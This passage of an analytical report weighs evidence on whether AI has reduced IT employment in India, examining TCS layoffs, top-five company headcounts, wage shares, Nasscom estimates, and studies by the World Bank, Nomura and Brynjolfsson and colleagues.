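The 2025 annual report came out on 27 March 2026, six weeks after the ICRIER–OpenAI study. Its sample of 270,472 households is more than two and a half times the previous size, which should make estimates for small industries much steadier. But the government changed how it selects households in January 2025, and the National Statistics Office warns that the results "may not be strictly comparable" with earlier ones. A rise or fall in IT employment between 2023–24 and 2025 could therefore come partly from the new method.

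The press note has no separate figure for IT, which falls within a broad group that also includes transport and storage. That group employed 5.8% of workers in both 2024 and 2025. With 616 million people at work in India, losing 600,000 IT jobs would lower the share by only 0.1 percentage points, so the steady 5.8% is weak evidence about IT employment. Unemployment among people with at least a secondary education fell from 7.0% to 6.5%, but a serious slump in IT would barely change that rate either.

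The government has published the individual survey records, so researchers can calculate IT employment for 2025 themselves. The first clean comparison will be between 2025 and 2026, because both years' surveys will have used the new method.

### Why did wages rise faster than revenue?

For nearly 750 IT companies in the CMIE database, wages rose from 37% of revenue to 49% in four years. We calculated the growth rates in the last two columns.

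| Financial year | Revenue (₹ crore) | Wages (₹ crore) | Wages as share of revenue | Revenue growth | Wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 1,720 | 644 | 37% | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 1,906 | 768 | 40% | 11% | 19% |
| 2022–23 | 2,114 | 943 | 45% | 11% | 23% |
| 2023–24 | 2,240 | 1,093 | 49% | 6% | 16% |
| 2024–25 | 2,450 | 1,190 | 49% | 9% | 9% |

The rupee amounts appear to be averages per company, although Mishra and colleagues don't label them that way. They can't be totals, because TCS alone had revenue of about ₹255,000 crore in 2024–25, more than a hundred times the last figure in the table, ₹2,450 crore. If that figure is the average per company, 750 companies earned a combined $215 billion or so. That is plausible, since Nasscom estimates the industry's revenue that year at just under $300 billion.

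The authors write that the wage bill has grown "to accommodate more skilled talent" as firms adopt AI, but the timing suggests that competition for staff drove it up instead. About two-thirds of the rise in the wage share had happened by March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2021 and 2022, firms were hiring at record speed and losing more than a fifth of their staff each year, so they had to pay more to recruit and keep people. The share stopped rising in 2024–25, the most recent year and the one in which AI is most likely to have had an effect.

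A rising wage share does not rule out labour-saving technology, because the effect on the share depends on how vendors bill. Suppose ten developers cost a vendor 50 and bring in 100, and AI then lets eight do the work. If the price is fixed, wages fall to 40% of revenue. If the vendor bills by the hour, revenue falls to 80 and the wage bill to 40, so the share stays at 50%. The plateau at 49% could therefore mean that AI had saved no labour by March 2025, or that it had saved some and clients got the savings back through lower bills.

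The wage share also doesn't measure the number of jobs. It depends on average pay and revenue per employee, and over the four years average pay grew about 30% faster than revenue per employee. A company can have the same wage bill with many low-paid employees or fewer highly paid ones. Mishra and colleagues say the wage bill doubled, but it rose by 85%, and they don't report how many employees it covered.

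### What do the largest payrolls show?

The quarterly headcounts of the top five companies are more useful here because they are exact, frequent and recent. The company reports give these net changes:

| Period | Net change in top-five headcount |
|---|---|
| April–September 2025 | +3,097 |
| October–December 2025 | −3,080 |
| January–March 2026 | −7,406 |
| April–September 2026 | +16,055 |

The five companies had 17 more employees after the first nine months of FY26 than at the start of the year, but 7,389 fewer by the end of it. Over all 18 months, their headcount grew by 8,666, or about 0.6% of a combined workforce of roughly 1.5 million. That is little growth for companies that were the industry's major recruiters during the boom.

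The gain was only 17 people because TCS shrank by 25,816 in those nine months while the other four companies together grew by about as much. Between January and March 2026, the five companies lost 7,406 people overall even though TCS grew, so the other four must have lost more than that. Anyone who followed only TCS would have seen a sharp fall in 2025 and a recovery in early 2026, and missed the opposite changes in the rest of the group.

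Some of the growth also came from an acquisition. In December 2025, Wipro completed its purchase of a digital services business with more than 5,600 employees from the electronics company Harman. Those employees already had jobs, some of them outside India. Without them, the top five companies' combined headcount would have fallen by more than 5,000 in the first nine months of FY26.

The same correction is harder to make for April to September 2026. Infosys's headcount barely changed in the first of those quarters, then rose by 4,480 in the second. The brokerage Kotak had expected acquisitions to add 1.7 percentage points to Infosys's revenue growth this year. If the acquired businesses earn as much per employee as Infosys does, they would add about 5,600 people, enough to explain the whole increase. If they are consultancies that charge much more per person, or if some of the purchases haven't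 closed, the number would be far smaller.

Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsight, told Business Standard that the half-year gain was only 11,000 to 12,000. He gave no reason for the difference, but leaving out acquired staff could produce a gap of that size. He expects the top five to add fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 people over the full year. The same companies shrank in both FY24 and FY26, so this would not be a record low for the past decade, as he claims. He also says the increase isn't a revival, because demand has not recovered, and that claim is more plausible.

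Headcounts also leave out subcontractors, so they understate how much labour companies such as TCS use. According to Business Standard, spending on subcontractors has surged at some of these companies, partly because stricter American visa rules have forced the companies to hire more people locally. TCS's finance chief, Samir Seksaria, said the company had also invested in "a higher bench", meaning more employees who are waiting for a project, which makes its headcount overstate how much labour it currently needs.

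### What happened at TCS?

On 27 July 2025, TCS announced that it would lay off about 2% of its employees during FY26, or roughly 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior grades. No Indian IT company had previously announced a cut that large.

| Date | TCS headcount | Change since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 613,069 | – |
| September 2025 | 593,314 | −19,755 |
| December 2025 | 582,163 | −11,151 |
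| September 2026 | 598,056 | +15,893 |

TCS's workforce fell by 30,906, or 5%, in six months, about two and a half times the roughly 12,000 layoffs it had announced. Business Standard writes that TCS decided to lay off "nearly 20,000 people", but that number matches the net fall in headcount between June and September 2025. TCS said in October that it had released around 6,000 people so far.

Ordinary resignations can account for the rest. At an attrition rate of 13%, about 20,000 people leave a company of this size every quarter. TCS could have shrunk by 19,755 in three months without laying anyone off, just by not hiring. If it did lay off 6,000 people, it must have hired roughly as many. If the layoffs stopped at 12,000, TCS shed more than 18,000 of the 30,906 jobs by not replacing people who resigned.

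The Nascent Information Technology Employees Senate (NITES), a union for IT workers, alleged that TCS managers were pressing employees to resign. It told the chief minister of Maharashtra in a letter that about 2,500 people in Pune had been forced out or abruptly dismissed. TCS called the claims inaccurate and said that only a limited number of employees were affected and that they had received severance pay.

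If NITES is right, company records count some layoffs as attrition, because an employee who signs a resignation letter after her manager tells her to resign or be dismissed is recorded as leaving voluntarily. Neither side has published evidence that would settle how often this happened. A forced resignation reduces headcount by one, as any other departure does, so the 5% fall is more certain than either the 6,000 or the 2,500 figure.

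### Was it a mass layoff?

For the people who worked at TCS, the planned cuts are hard to call anything but a mass layoff. American law generally applies that term when 500 jobs are lost at one site within 30 days, regardless of the share of the site's workforce. TCS planned to dismiss 12,000 people, 24 times as many, though over a year and at many sites.

The 12,000 jobs cut at TCS are only about 0.2% of the industry's total, so the layoffs alone don't contradict the study's finding on "large-scale job losses". But the study never mentions them, although they happened at the industry's largest company a few months before the survey. The press release's phrase "not triggering mass lay-off" is harder to defend, because a reader would naturally take it to mean that no layoffs like those at TCS had occurred. It could still be accurate if AI didn't cause the layoffs.

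### Did AI cause the TCS layoffs?

K Krithivasan, the company's chief executive, denied that AI had made the cuts possible by raising productivity by some 20%. He blamed mismatched skills and the difficulty of finding projects for some employees. The official announcement was less clear-cut, because it presented the layoffs as part of a programme to become "future-ready" that included using AI on a large scale.

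Krithivasan had a commercial reason to play down AI. A vendor that admits to needing a fifth fewer people on its projects can expect its clients to ask for a matching price cut. But many chief executives would rather blame layoffs on a new technology than on weak sales, and he didn't blame AI.

TCS's revenue in April–June 2025 was about 3% lower than a year earlier, excluding exchange-rate changes, so the company didn't have enough work for all its staff, for reasons unrelated to AI. Its later hiring is also evidence against a lasting fall in its need for labour. By September 2026 TCS had reversed about half of the fall in its headcount, and it recruited 10,000 new graduates in a single quarter.

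Dismissing experienced staff and hiring juniors is roughly the opposite of what most accounts of AI predict, and of ICRIER's finding that firms are moving from entry-level to mid-level workers. It resembles ordinary cost-cutting, since a graduate earns a small fraction of a senior manager's salary. AI could still have contributed, because a manager who coordinates 30 people and reports on their progress is less useful if AI tools track the work. TCS may have found it hard to place such managers in new roles for that reason. Weak demand and cost-cutting probably explain most of the layoffs, and AI probably affected who was hardest to redeploy.

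### How did the industry grow while its giants stalled?

Nasscom estimates that the industry added about 140,000 jobs in FY26, bringing the total to 5.9 million. Since the top five companies lost 7,389, the other employers must have added around 147,000. They had about 4.2 million people at the start of the year, so they grew by roughly 3.5% while the top five shrank by 0.5%.

The counts don't match perfectly because the companies include their staff abroad and Nasscom published its estimate in February 2026, before the top five lost 7,406 people in the final quarter. That loss is only about 5% of the 140,000, so it hardly changes the result.

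Much of the growth probably took place at GCCs. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov estimated that GCCs employed about 1.9 million people in FY24. Growth of 7% a year there would supply nearly all of the 140,000 jobs. Smaller IT companies, some of which are winning business from the largest ones, would also account for some of the growth.

Some of this growth comes from clients moving work from the Indian giants to their own GCCs. If 500 jobs move this way, the industry's total doesn't change, and AI may have played no part. A standstill at the top five and growth in GCCs are therefore weak evidence of whether AI is destroying or creating jobs.

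Nasscom represents the companies it counts and has an interest in showing a healthy industry. It doesn't seem to hide bad years, though, since it reported only 60,000 new jobs for FY24. The greater problem is that nobody else publishes a comparable total, so the claim that employment was still growing when ICRIER did its interviews depends almost entirely on this one estimate. If the estimate were too high by 2.4% of the workforce, there would have been no growth.

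### How much of the change is due to AI?

None of these records identifies a cause. Recruiters' accounts come closest because they separate different kinds of work. Neeti Sharma of TeamLease Digital, who put the fall in overall IT hiring at 3%, told Business Standard that hiring for AI, cloud, cybersecurity and specialised engineering jobs is growing by about 16% a year. If those specialities make up a quarter of all hiring, hiring for everything else has fallen by about 9%. She attributes the layoffs in routine technical work to AI and warns that those laid off may lack the skills for the new jobs.

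In August, IANS's *Indian IT sector's recruitment grows 10 pc annually* (2026) reported that demand for technology work had risen by 10% in a year, even as entry-level IT roles declined. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sharma's 3% fall, because "technology work" can include jobs at banks, shops and manufacturers. It does suggest that some of the work is moving to employers outside the traditional IT companies. Both accounts describe a change in who gets hired, and neither shows that AI has reduced the total.

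By a rough calculation, the industry would have ended FY26 with about 210,000 more employees if headcount had grown as fast as Nasscom estimates revenue did. AI could account for all of that gap or very little of it. If AI also lowered prices, the same revenue represents more work, so AI could have saved the labour of more than 210,000 employees.

Even a third of the gap would be 70,000 jobs, nearly six times the number that TCS planned to cut. Because firms never created those jobs, nobody would have been dismissed from them, and they would not appear as losses in the company headcounts or the PLFS.

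## What do other studies find, in India and abroad?

Jobs that firms never created leave no record, so researchers have to estimate their number, usually by comparing workers or firms that AI affects heavily with those it affects less.

Suppose software testing jobs grew by 8% a year before ChatGPT and 2% a year after it, while chip design jobs, which AI affected little, grew by 7% and then 5%. Growth slowed by six percentage points in testing and two in chip design, so a researcher would attribute only the remaining four points to AI. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a weak economy. The estimate will be wrong if something other than AI affected one group more at the same time. That is a real danger in Indian IT, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same quarter that headcount at the top five companies began to fall.

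### Did the more exposed Indian firms slow down more?

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock*, a July 2026 preprint, applies this method to 13 listed Indian IT firms from FY10 to FY25. The author rated each firm's exposure by averaging the occupational scores from *GPTs are GPTs* across its lines of business. Net hiring is the number of people who join minus the number who leave, as a share of the workforce.

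| Firms | Annual net hiring before the 2022 shock | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exposure | 8.3% | 3.1% | −5.2 points |
| Low exposure (engineering and R&D) | About 7.7% | About 7.7% | About 0 |

The high-exposure firms kept growing on average, but much more slowly, which fits what most of ICRIER's respondents reported.

The formal estimates are less clear. In the full data, a firm one standard deviation more exposed than another had net hiring only about 0.4 percentage points lower after 2022, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. When the author kept only the better-quality data, the estimated gap grew to about 3.9 points and became statistically significant.

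A tenfold difference between two versions of the same estimate is a reason for caution. Some of the headcounts in the dataset are estimates, and if the author filled gaps by assuming steady growth, those figures would not show a sudden slowdown. In that case, the version based on better data would be more accurate. But with only 13 firms, one or two unusual ones could also produce the result. The code that reproduces the paper's numbers uses a standard method that tends to understate uncertainty when there are so few firms.

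The comparison group is another weakness, because its engineering firms design products for manufacturers, whose budgets may not follow those of the banks and retailers that buy other IT services. If banks cut back harder in 2023, the high-exposure firms would have slowed more even without AI. The author found no similar slowdown after an earlier wave of cloud computing and machine learning in 2015–16. This shows that exposed firms don't slow down after every new technology, but it doesn't rule out a slump in demand that happened to start in 2022.

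Revenue per employee rose by about 8% more for each standard deviation of exposure, though this estimate is imprecise too. The author interprets slower hiring and higher productivity as "augmentation rather than displacement". But these figures, like ICRIER's productivity results, could equally reflect displacement.

### What do job adverts show?

The World Bank (2025) analysed 28 million online job adverts from 2020 to 2025, mostly for white-collar work in Indian cities, for its October 2025 *South Asia Development Update*. Its economists sorted occupations by exposure to AI, and then by how far people are likely to remain essential to the work. A teacher and a call centre agent are both highly exposed, but the teacher's job depends more on dealing with people in person. The economists call jobs like the teacher's complementary to AI.

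After ChatGPT's release, adverts for the jobs most exposed to AI and least complementary to it fell by about 20% compared with adverts for less exposed jobs. Adverts for exposed jobs that were highly complementary to AI didn't fall in this way. The slowdown was greatest in IT and business services, and among entry-level and upper-middle-skilled workers.

The 20% fall is relative to adverts for other jobs. If adverts for other jobs grew by 25% and adverts for exposed jobs stayed the same, they would be 20% lower in relative terms.

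This result agrees with ICRIER's on entry-level work but conflicts with it on software developers. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* lists developers, accountants, proofreaders and call centre agents among the jobs for which adverts are falling. It finds that adverts for lawyers kept pace with those for less exposed jobs. ICRIER's respondents, by contrast, reported rising demand for developers and falling demand for legal professionals.

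The sources may conflict partly because they measure different things. The adverts cover employers of every kind, while ICRIER surveyed only IT firms. Large IT firms also recruit many of their developers on campus and may never advertise those jobs online. The advert data also end in early 2025, months before ICRIER's interviews. But none of this makes it likely that developers were in greater demand *because of* AI, which is what ICRIER asked about.

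But the World Bank's figure probably overstates AI's effect. Its economists found that adverts for jobs exposed to AI declined "immediately and substantially" after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Few firms can reorganise their work around a chatbot within weeks, and the first version of ChatGPT wrote poor code by later standards. Technology hiring was already slowing for other reasons. The data also begin in 2020, so the period before ChatGPT covers only a pandemic and a hiring boom, which makes it hard to tell what normal hiring would have been.

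AI also created some demand for workers. The share of South Asian job adverts that mentioned AI skills rose from 2.9% in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, and those jobs paid nearly 30% more than other white-collar jobs.

#### Have later World Bank reports changed the picture?

In a February 2026 presentation, the World Bank (2026) reported that rapid adoption of AI in business process outsourcing had accompanied both a surge in exports and job losses among younger, upper-middle-skilled workers. If AI caused both, growing demand didn't prevent the job losses, which matters for ICRIER's argument that growing demand will make up for the labour AI saves. However, the presentation doesn't establish that AI caused either.

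The World Bank's April 2026 update found slower hiring at multinationals' local affiliates and at firms that supply global value chains, according to Policy Circle's *India’s outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom*. Many GCCs are such affiliates. GCCs probably accounted for much of the industry's recent job growth, but they could have slowed their hiring and still grown. The World Bank (2026) used Google's Gemini model to classify firms as multinational or domestic from their names. If the model made random mistakes, the true difference between the two groups is probably larger than the measured one.

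The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Update, October 2026* (2026) is more encouraging about demand. Since the release of ChatGPT, South Asian suppliers have gained American customers faster when both supplier and customer work in industries more exposed to AI. This somewhat supports the view that AI brings Indian firms new business. But the economists counted business relationships regardless of their size, and a new contract may need few people.

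#### Did earlier kinds of AI reduce hiring in India?

In *AI and Services-Led Growth*, Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2024) estimated the reduction in Indian job adverts caused by earlier kinds of AI. They compared adverts from about 25,000 establishments in 2010–12 and 2017–19, and used each establishment's existing jobs to predict whether it would adopt AI.

For each 1% rise in the predicted chance of adopting AI, growth in adverts for non-AI jobs was 8.1 percentage points lower over the whole period. Growth in all job adverts was 7.8 points lower, so new AI jobs offset very little of the loss. The researchers also found lower demand when they looked at whole firms.

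But they found no such effect across whole districts by 2020. Other employers may have hired the people AI adopters no longer wanted, or too few firms may have adopted AI to affect a district's total. Lower hiring at firms that adopt a technology may therefore not show up in an industry's total employment.

### How did Nomura count AI jobs?

The most optimistic Indian figure comes from the bank Nomura. Business Today summed up its August 2026 report as 2.6 AI jobs gained for every one lost. The Next Web's *In India, AI is creating more jobs than it destroys, Nomura finds* (2026) gives the underlying counts as 83,100 AI-related hires in India since 2022, against 31,921 jobs lost through layoffs and attrition.

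Nomura economists Sonal Varma and Si Ying Toh used 69 cases from news reports to count jobs gained and lost. Their totals for Asia were 130,758 gained and 60,654 lost. If the 69 cases cover the whole region, they average almost 2,800 jobs each, so a few large announcements could determine the ratio of gains to losses.

News reports also cover hiring and job losses unevenly. A company that teaches AI skills to 10,000 graduates it would have recruited anyway can announce 10,000 AI hires, while one that stops replacing people who resign announces nothing. TCS alone shrank by 30,906 people in six months of 2025, nearly as many as Nomura counted for the whole country in more than four years. Most of those TCS jobs probably disappeared without an announcement, and AI may have had little to do with the losses.

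The ratio therefore can't show whether AI has raised or lowered total employment. Nomura's description of who gained and lost jobs is more informative. The people who lost their jobs mostly worked in support teams that chatbots replaced, and Nomura's economists warn that such workers "rarely transition to AI engineering roles". Like ICRIER's respondents, the economists see weaker demand for entry-level workers and stronger demand for experienced staff who understand the business. The Next Web reports that most of the AI hires were IT services graduates, but this is consistent with weaker entry-level demand if AI-related jobs are a growing share of a shrinking graduate intake.

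Layoffs have continued since Nomura's count. In December, Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) reported that more than 18,000 Indian technology jobs had been cut or put at risk during the year. The total, about 0.3% of the industry's workforce, includes restructuring as well as cuts linked to AI.

### What happened to young workers in the United States?

India has no public payroll data detailed enough to follow young developers from month to month, but the United States has private records that are. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. The data in the paper's August 2026 version run to June 2026.

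Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% after November 2022, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. The picture is very different for workers aged 22 to 25:

| Occupations, workers aged 22–25 | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The most exposed two-fifths | −11% |
| The other three-fifths | +10% |

For every 100 young workers in each group of occupations in 2022, there were 89 in the exposed occupations and 110 in the others by June 2026. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers say that young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

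The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs didn't leave or lose their posts more often than before. ICRIER's respondents described much the same pattern in India, with less hiring, fewer entry-level staff and no sign of a general collapse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask the AI model Claude to do, which let them separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell where AI mostly did the task, but showed no such pattern where it mostly helped. This is a better test than ICRIER's of whether AI complements workers, because ICRIER relied on the same managers to judge both exposure and demand.

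#### How have the estimates changed?

The study's headline gap has grown from 13% to 16% to 19%, but part of that six-point increase comes from a change in method. The first two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, such as a fall in sales. The latest is a simple comparison without that adjustment. On the simple measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has grown by four points since then.

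Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that the firm-adjusted estimates were more sensitive to changes in how they prepared the data. The adjusted results still point towards a decline among young workers in exposed jobs, but their precision varies across samples. That weakens the case that AI, rather than trouble at particular firms, explains the gap.

#### What do the critics say?

Controlling for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates hardly changes the gap, although some economists have suggested that the sharp rise in rates in 2022 explains it. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring, since young people are harder to train remotely. In the ADP data, controlling for remote work reduces the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from about 18 percentage points to 15.

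Controlling for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation makes a much bigger difference, halving the same gap to about 9 points. In another sample, the gap falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. If recent graduates are struggling for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are closer to AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of that effect.

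Frank and colleagues found that jobs exposed to AI had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT was released. The ADP records show a similar pattern. The most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, then lost ground, and by November 2022 were roughly back to their 2018–19 position. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but young workers in those jobs kept falling behind for more than three years. The end of the boom can therefore explain only part of the fall.

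It is also unclear how far the result applies beyond ADP's clients. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP data, but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's large household survey, where it could have been due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. Those are the American industries most like Indian IT, so the discrepancy matters less here than for the American economy as a whole.

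The comparison with India has limits too. According to the World Bank's October 2026 update, 23.4% of formal Indian firms use AI, compared with 42.7% of American ones. Adoption is presumably much higher among Indian IT firms than in the rest of the country, and many of those firms' clients are American.

### Why do some studies find almost no effect?

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by Humlum and Vestergaard, uses administrative records from Denmark. Small effects on the whole workforce are compatible with the large effects on young workers in the American payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that study's ADP sample, and about 57% of them had jobs in the more exposed occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among those in exposed jobs comes to about 1% of total employment. The American executives in Baslandze and colleagues' study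 expected a small overall loss, but that too could mean a serious problem for new graduates.

Some researchers compare firms or workers that use AI with those that don't. This addresses the question most people care about more directly than comparing occupations by their exposure to AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that are already growing may adopt it sooner. AI can also affect firms that don't use it, for example by helping a competitor win their customers.

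Raymond and Dillon's study of Microsoft's coding assistant largely avoids the bias from firms' own choices. They found much less technical hiring but no detectable fall in technical headcount. The result comes from multinationals and may not apply to an Indian vendor, but it is the best evidence that AI itself, and not just a weak market, can produce the combination ICRIER found.

### What can each method detect?

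Imagine an IT firm with 10,000 employees, of whom 1,000 leave each year. Last year it hired 700 experienced people and 800 graduates. This year AI writes many of its routine tests, so it hires the same number of experienced people but only 500 graduates. Its headcount grows by 200 instead of 500. Each kind of study would record this differently:

| Method | What it would record | What it would miss |
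|---|---|---|
| Survey of managers | AI has reduced hiring | The 300 missing jobs, and whether the manager is right about the cause |
| Online job adverts | Perhaps nothing, if the firm recruits graduates on campus | How many people the firm actually hired |
| Payroll records | Fewer employees in their early twenties | Why there are fewer, and whether the graduates found work at firms outside the data |
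| Company headcounts | Growth of 2% instead of 5% | Which ages and occupations the change affected |
| Count of news reports | Nothing, unless the firm announces the change | Almost any job that a firm never created |

Payroll records would be the most useful source for ICRIER's question because they show hiring, departures and age together. Researchers would still need a good comparison group before they could attribute a change to AI. A survey has one advantage over all the other sources, because a manager may know why the firm cut its graduate intake, especially if AI replaced a specific piece of work.

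### Where do the studies agree?

Most of these studies find weaker hiring of young or entry-level workers without a collapse in total employment. ICRIER's survey, the World Bank's job adverts and the American payroll data all show this pattern. The 13-firm preprint's data can't separate new graduates from other staff, but they also show slower growth without an overall decline. In October 2026 Amar Ujala headlined a story on a World Bank report by saying that AI hadn't taken jobs away but the first rung of the career ladder had slipped.

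The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because they could share the same mistake. The World Bank, the preprint and the American payroll study all rank jobs using measures of AI exposure developed in the United States, and all look for a change around the end of 2022. If the end of the pandemic technology boom hit the same jobs at the same time, some of the damage attributed to AI in all three would be due to that slump. ICRIER's respondents lived through the same slump and could have made the same error.

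The studies also differ in whether they try to measure AI's effect at all:

| Evidence | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | An estimate of AI's effect, based on when firms' contracts came up for review |
| Copestake and colleagues | An estimate of the effect of an earlier kind of AI |
| World Bank adverts, 13-firm preprint | Estimates that are right only if exposed and less exposed jobs or firms would otherwise have followed similar trends |
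| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | A description of a trend, which the researchers say is not a causal estimate |
| Nomura | A count of cases that news reports linked to AI |
| ICRIER, Baslandze and colleagues | Managers' opinions about what AI has done or will do |

The two estimates that best rule out other causes both show that adopting AI reduced a firm's hiring. They concern different technologies, and neither covers Indian IT since ChatGPT's release, so they can't show how much of the industry's slowdown AI caused. But they make it less likely that ICRIER's respondents were simply blaming AI for the effects of a weak market.

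There is much less evidence for growth in exposed jobs. ICRIER found rising demand for the occupations that its respondents considered most exposed, while the World Bank found fewer adverts for software developers and the preprint found slower growth at more exposed firms. Differences between age groups could reconcile these results. In the American payroll data, employment in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations rose by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 but fell among those under 26. ICRIER asked about whole occupations, so the answers could not have shown such a difference.
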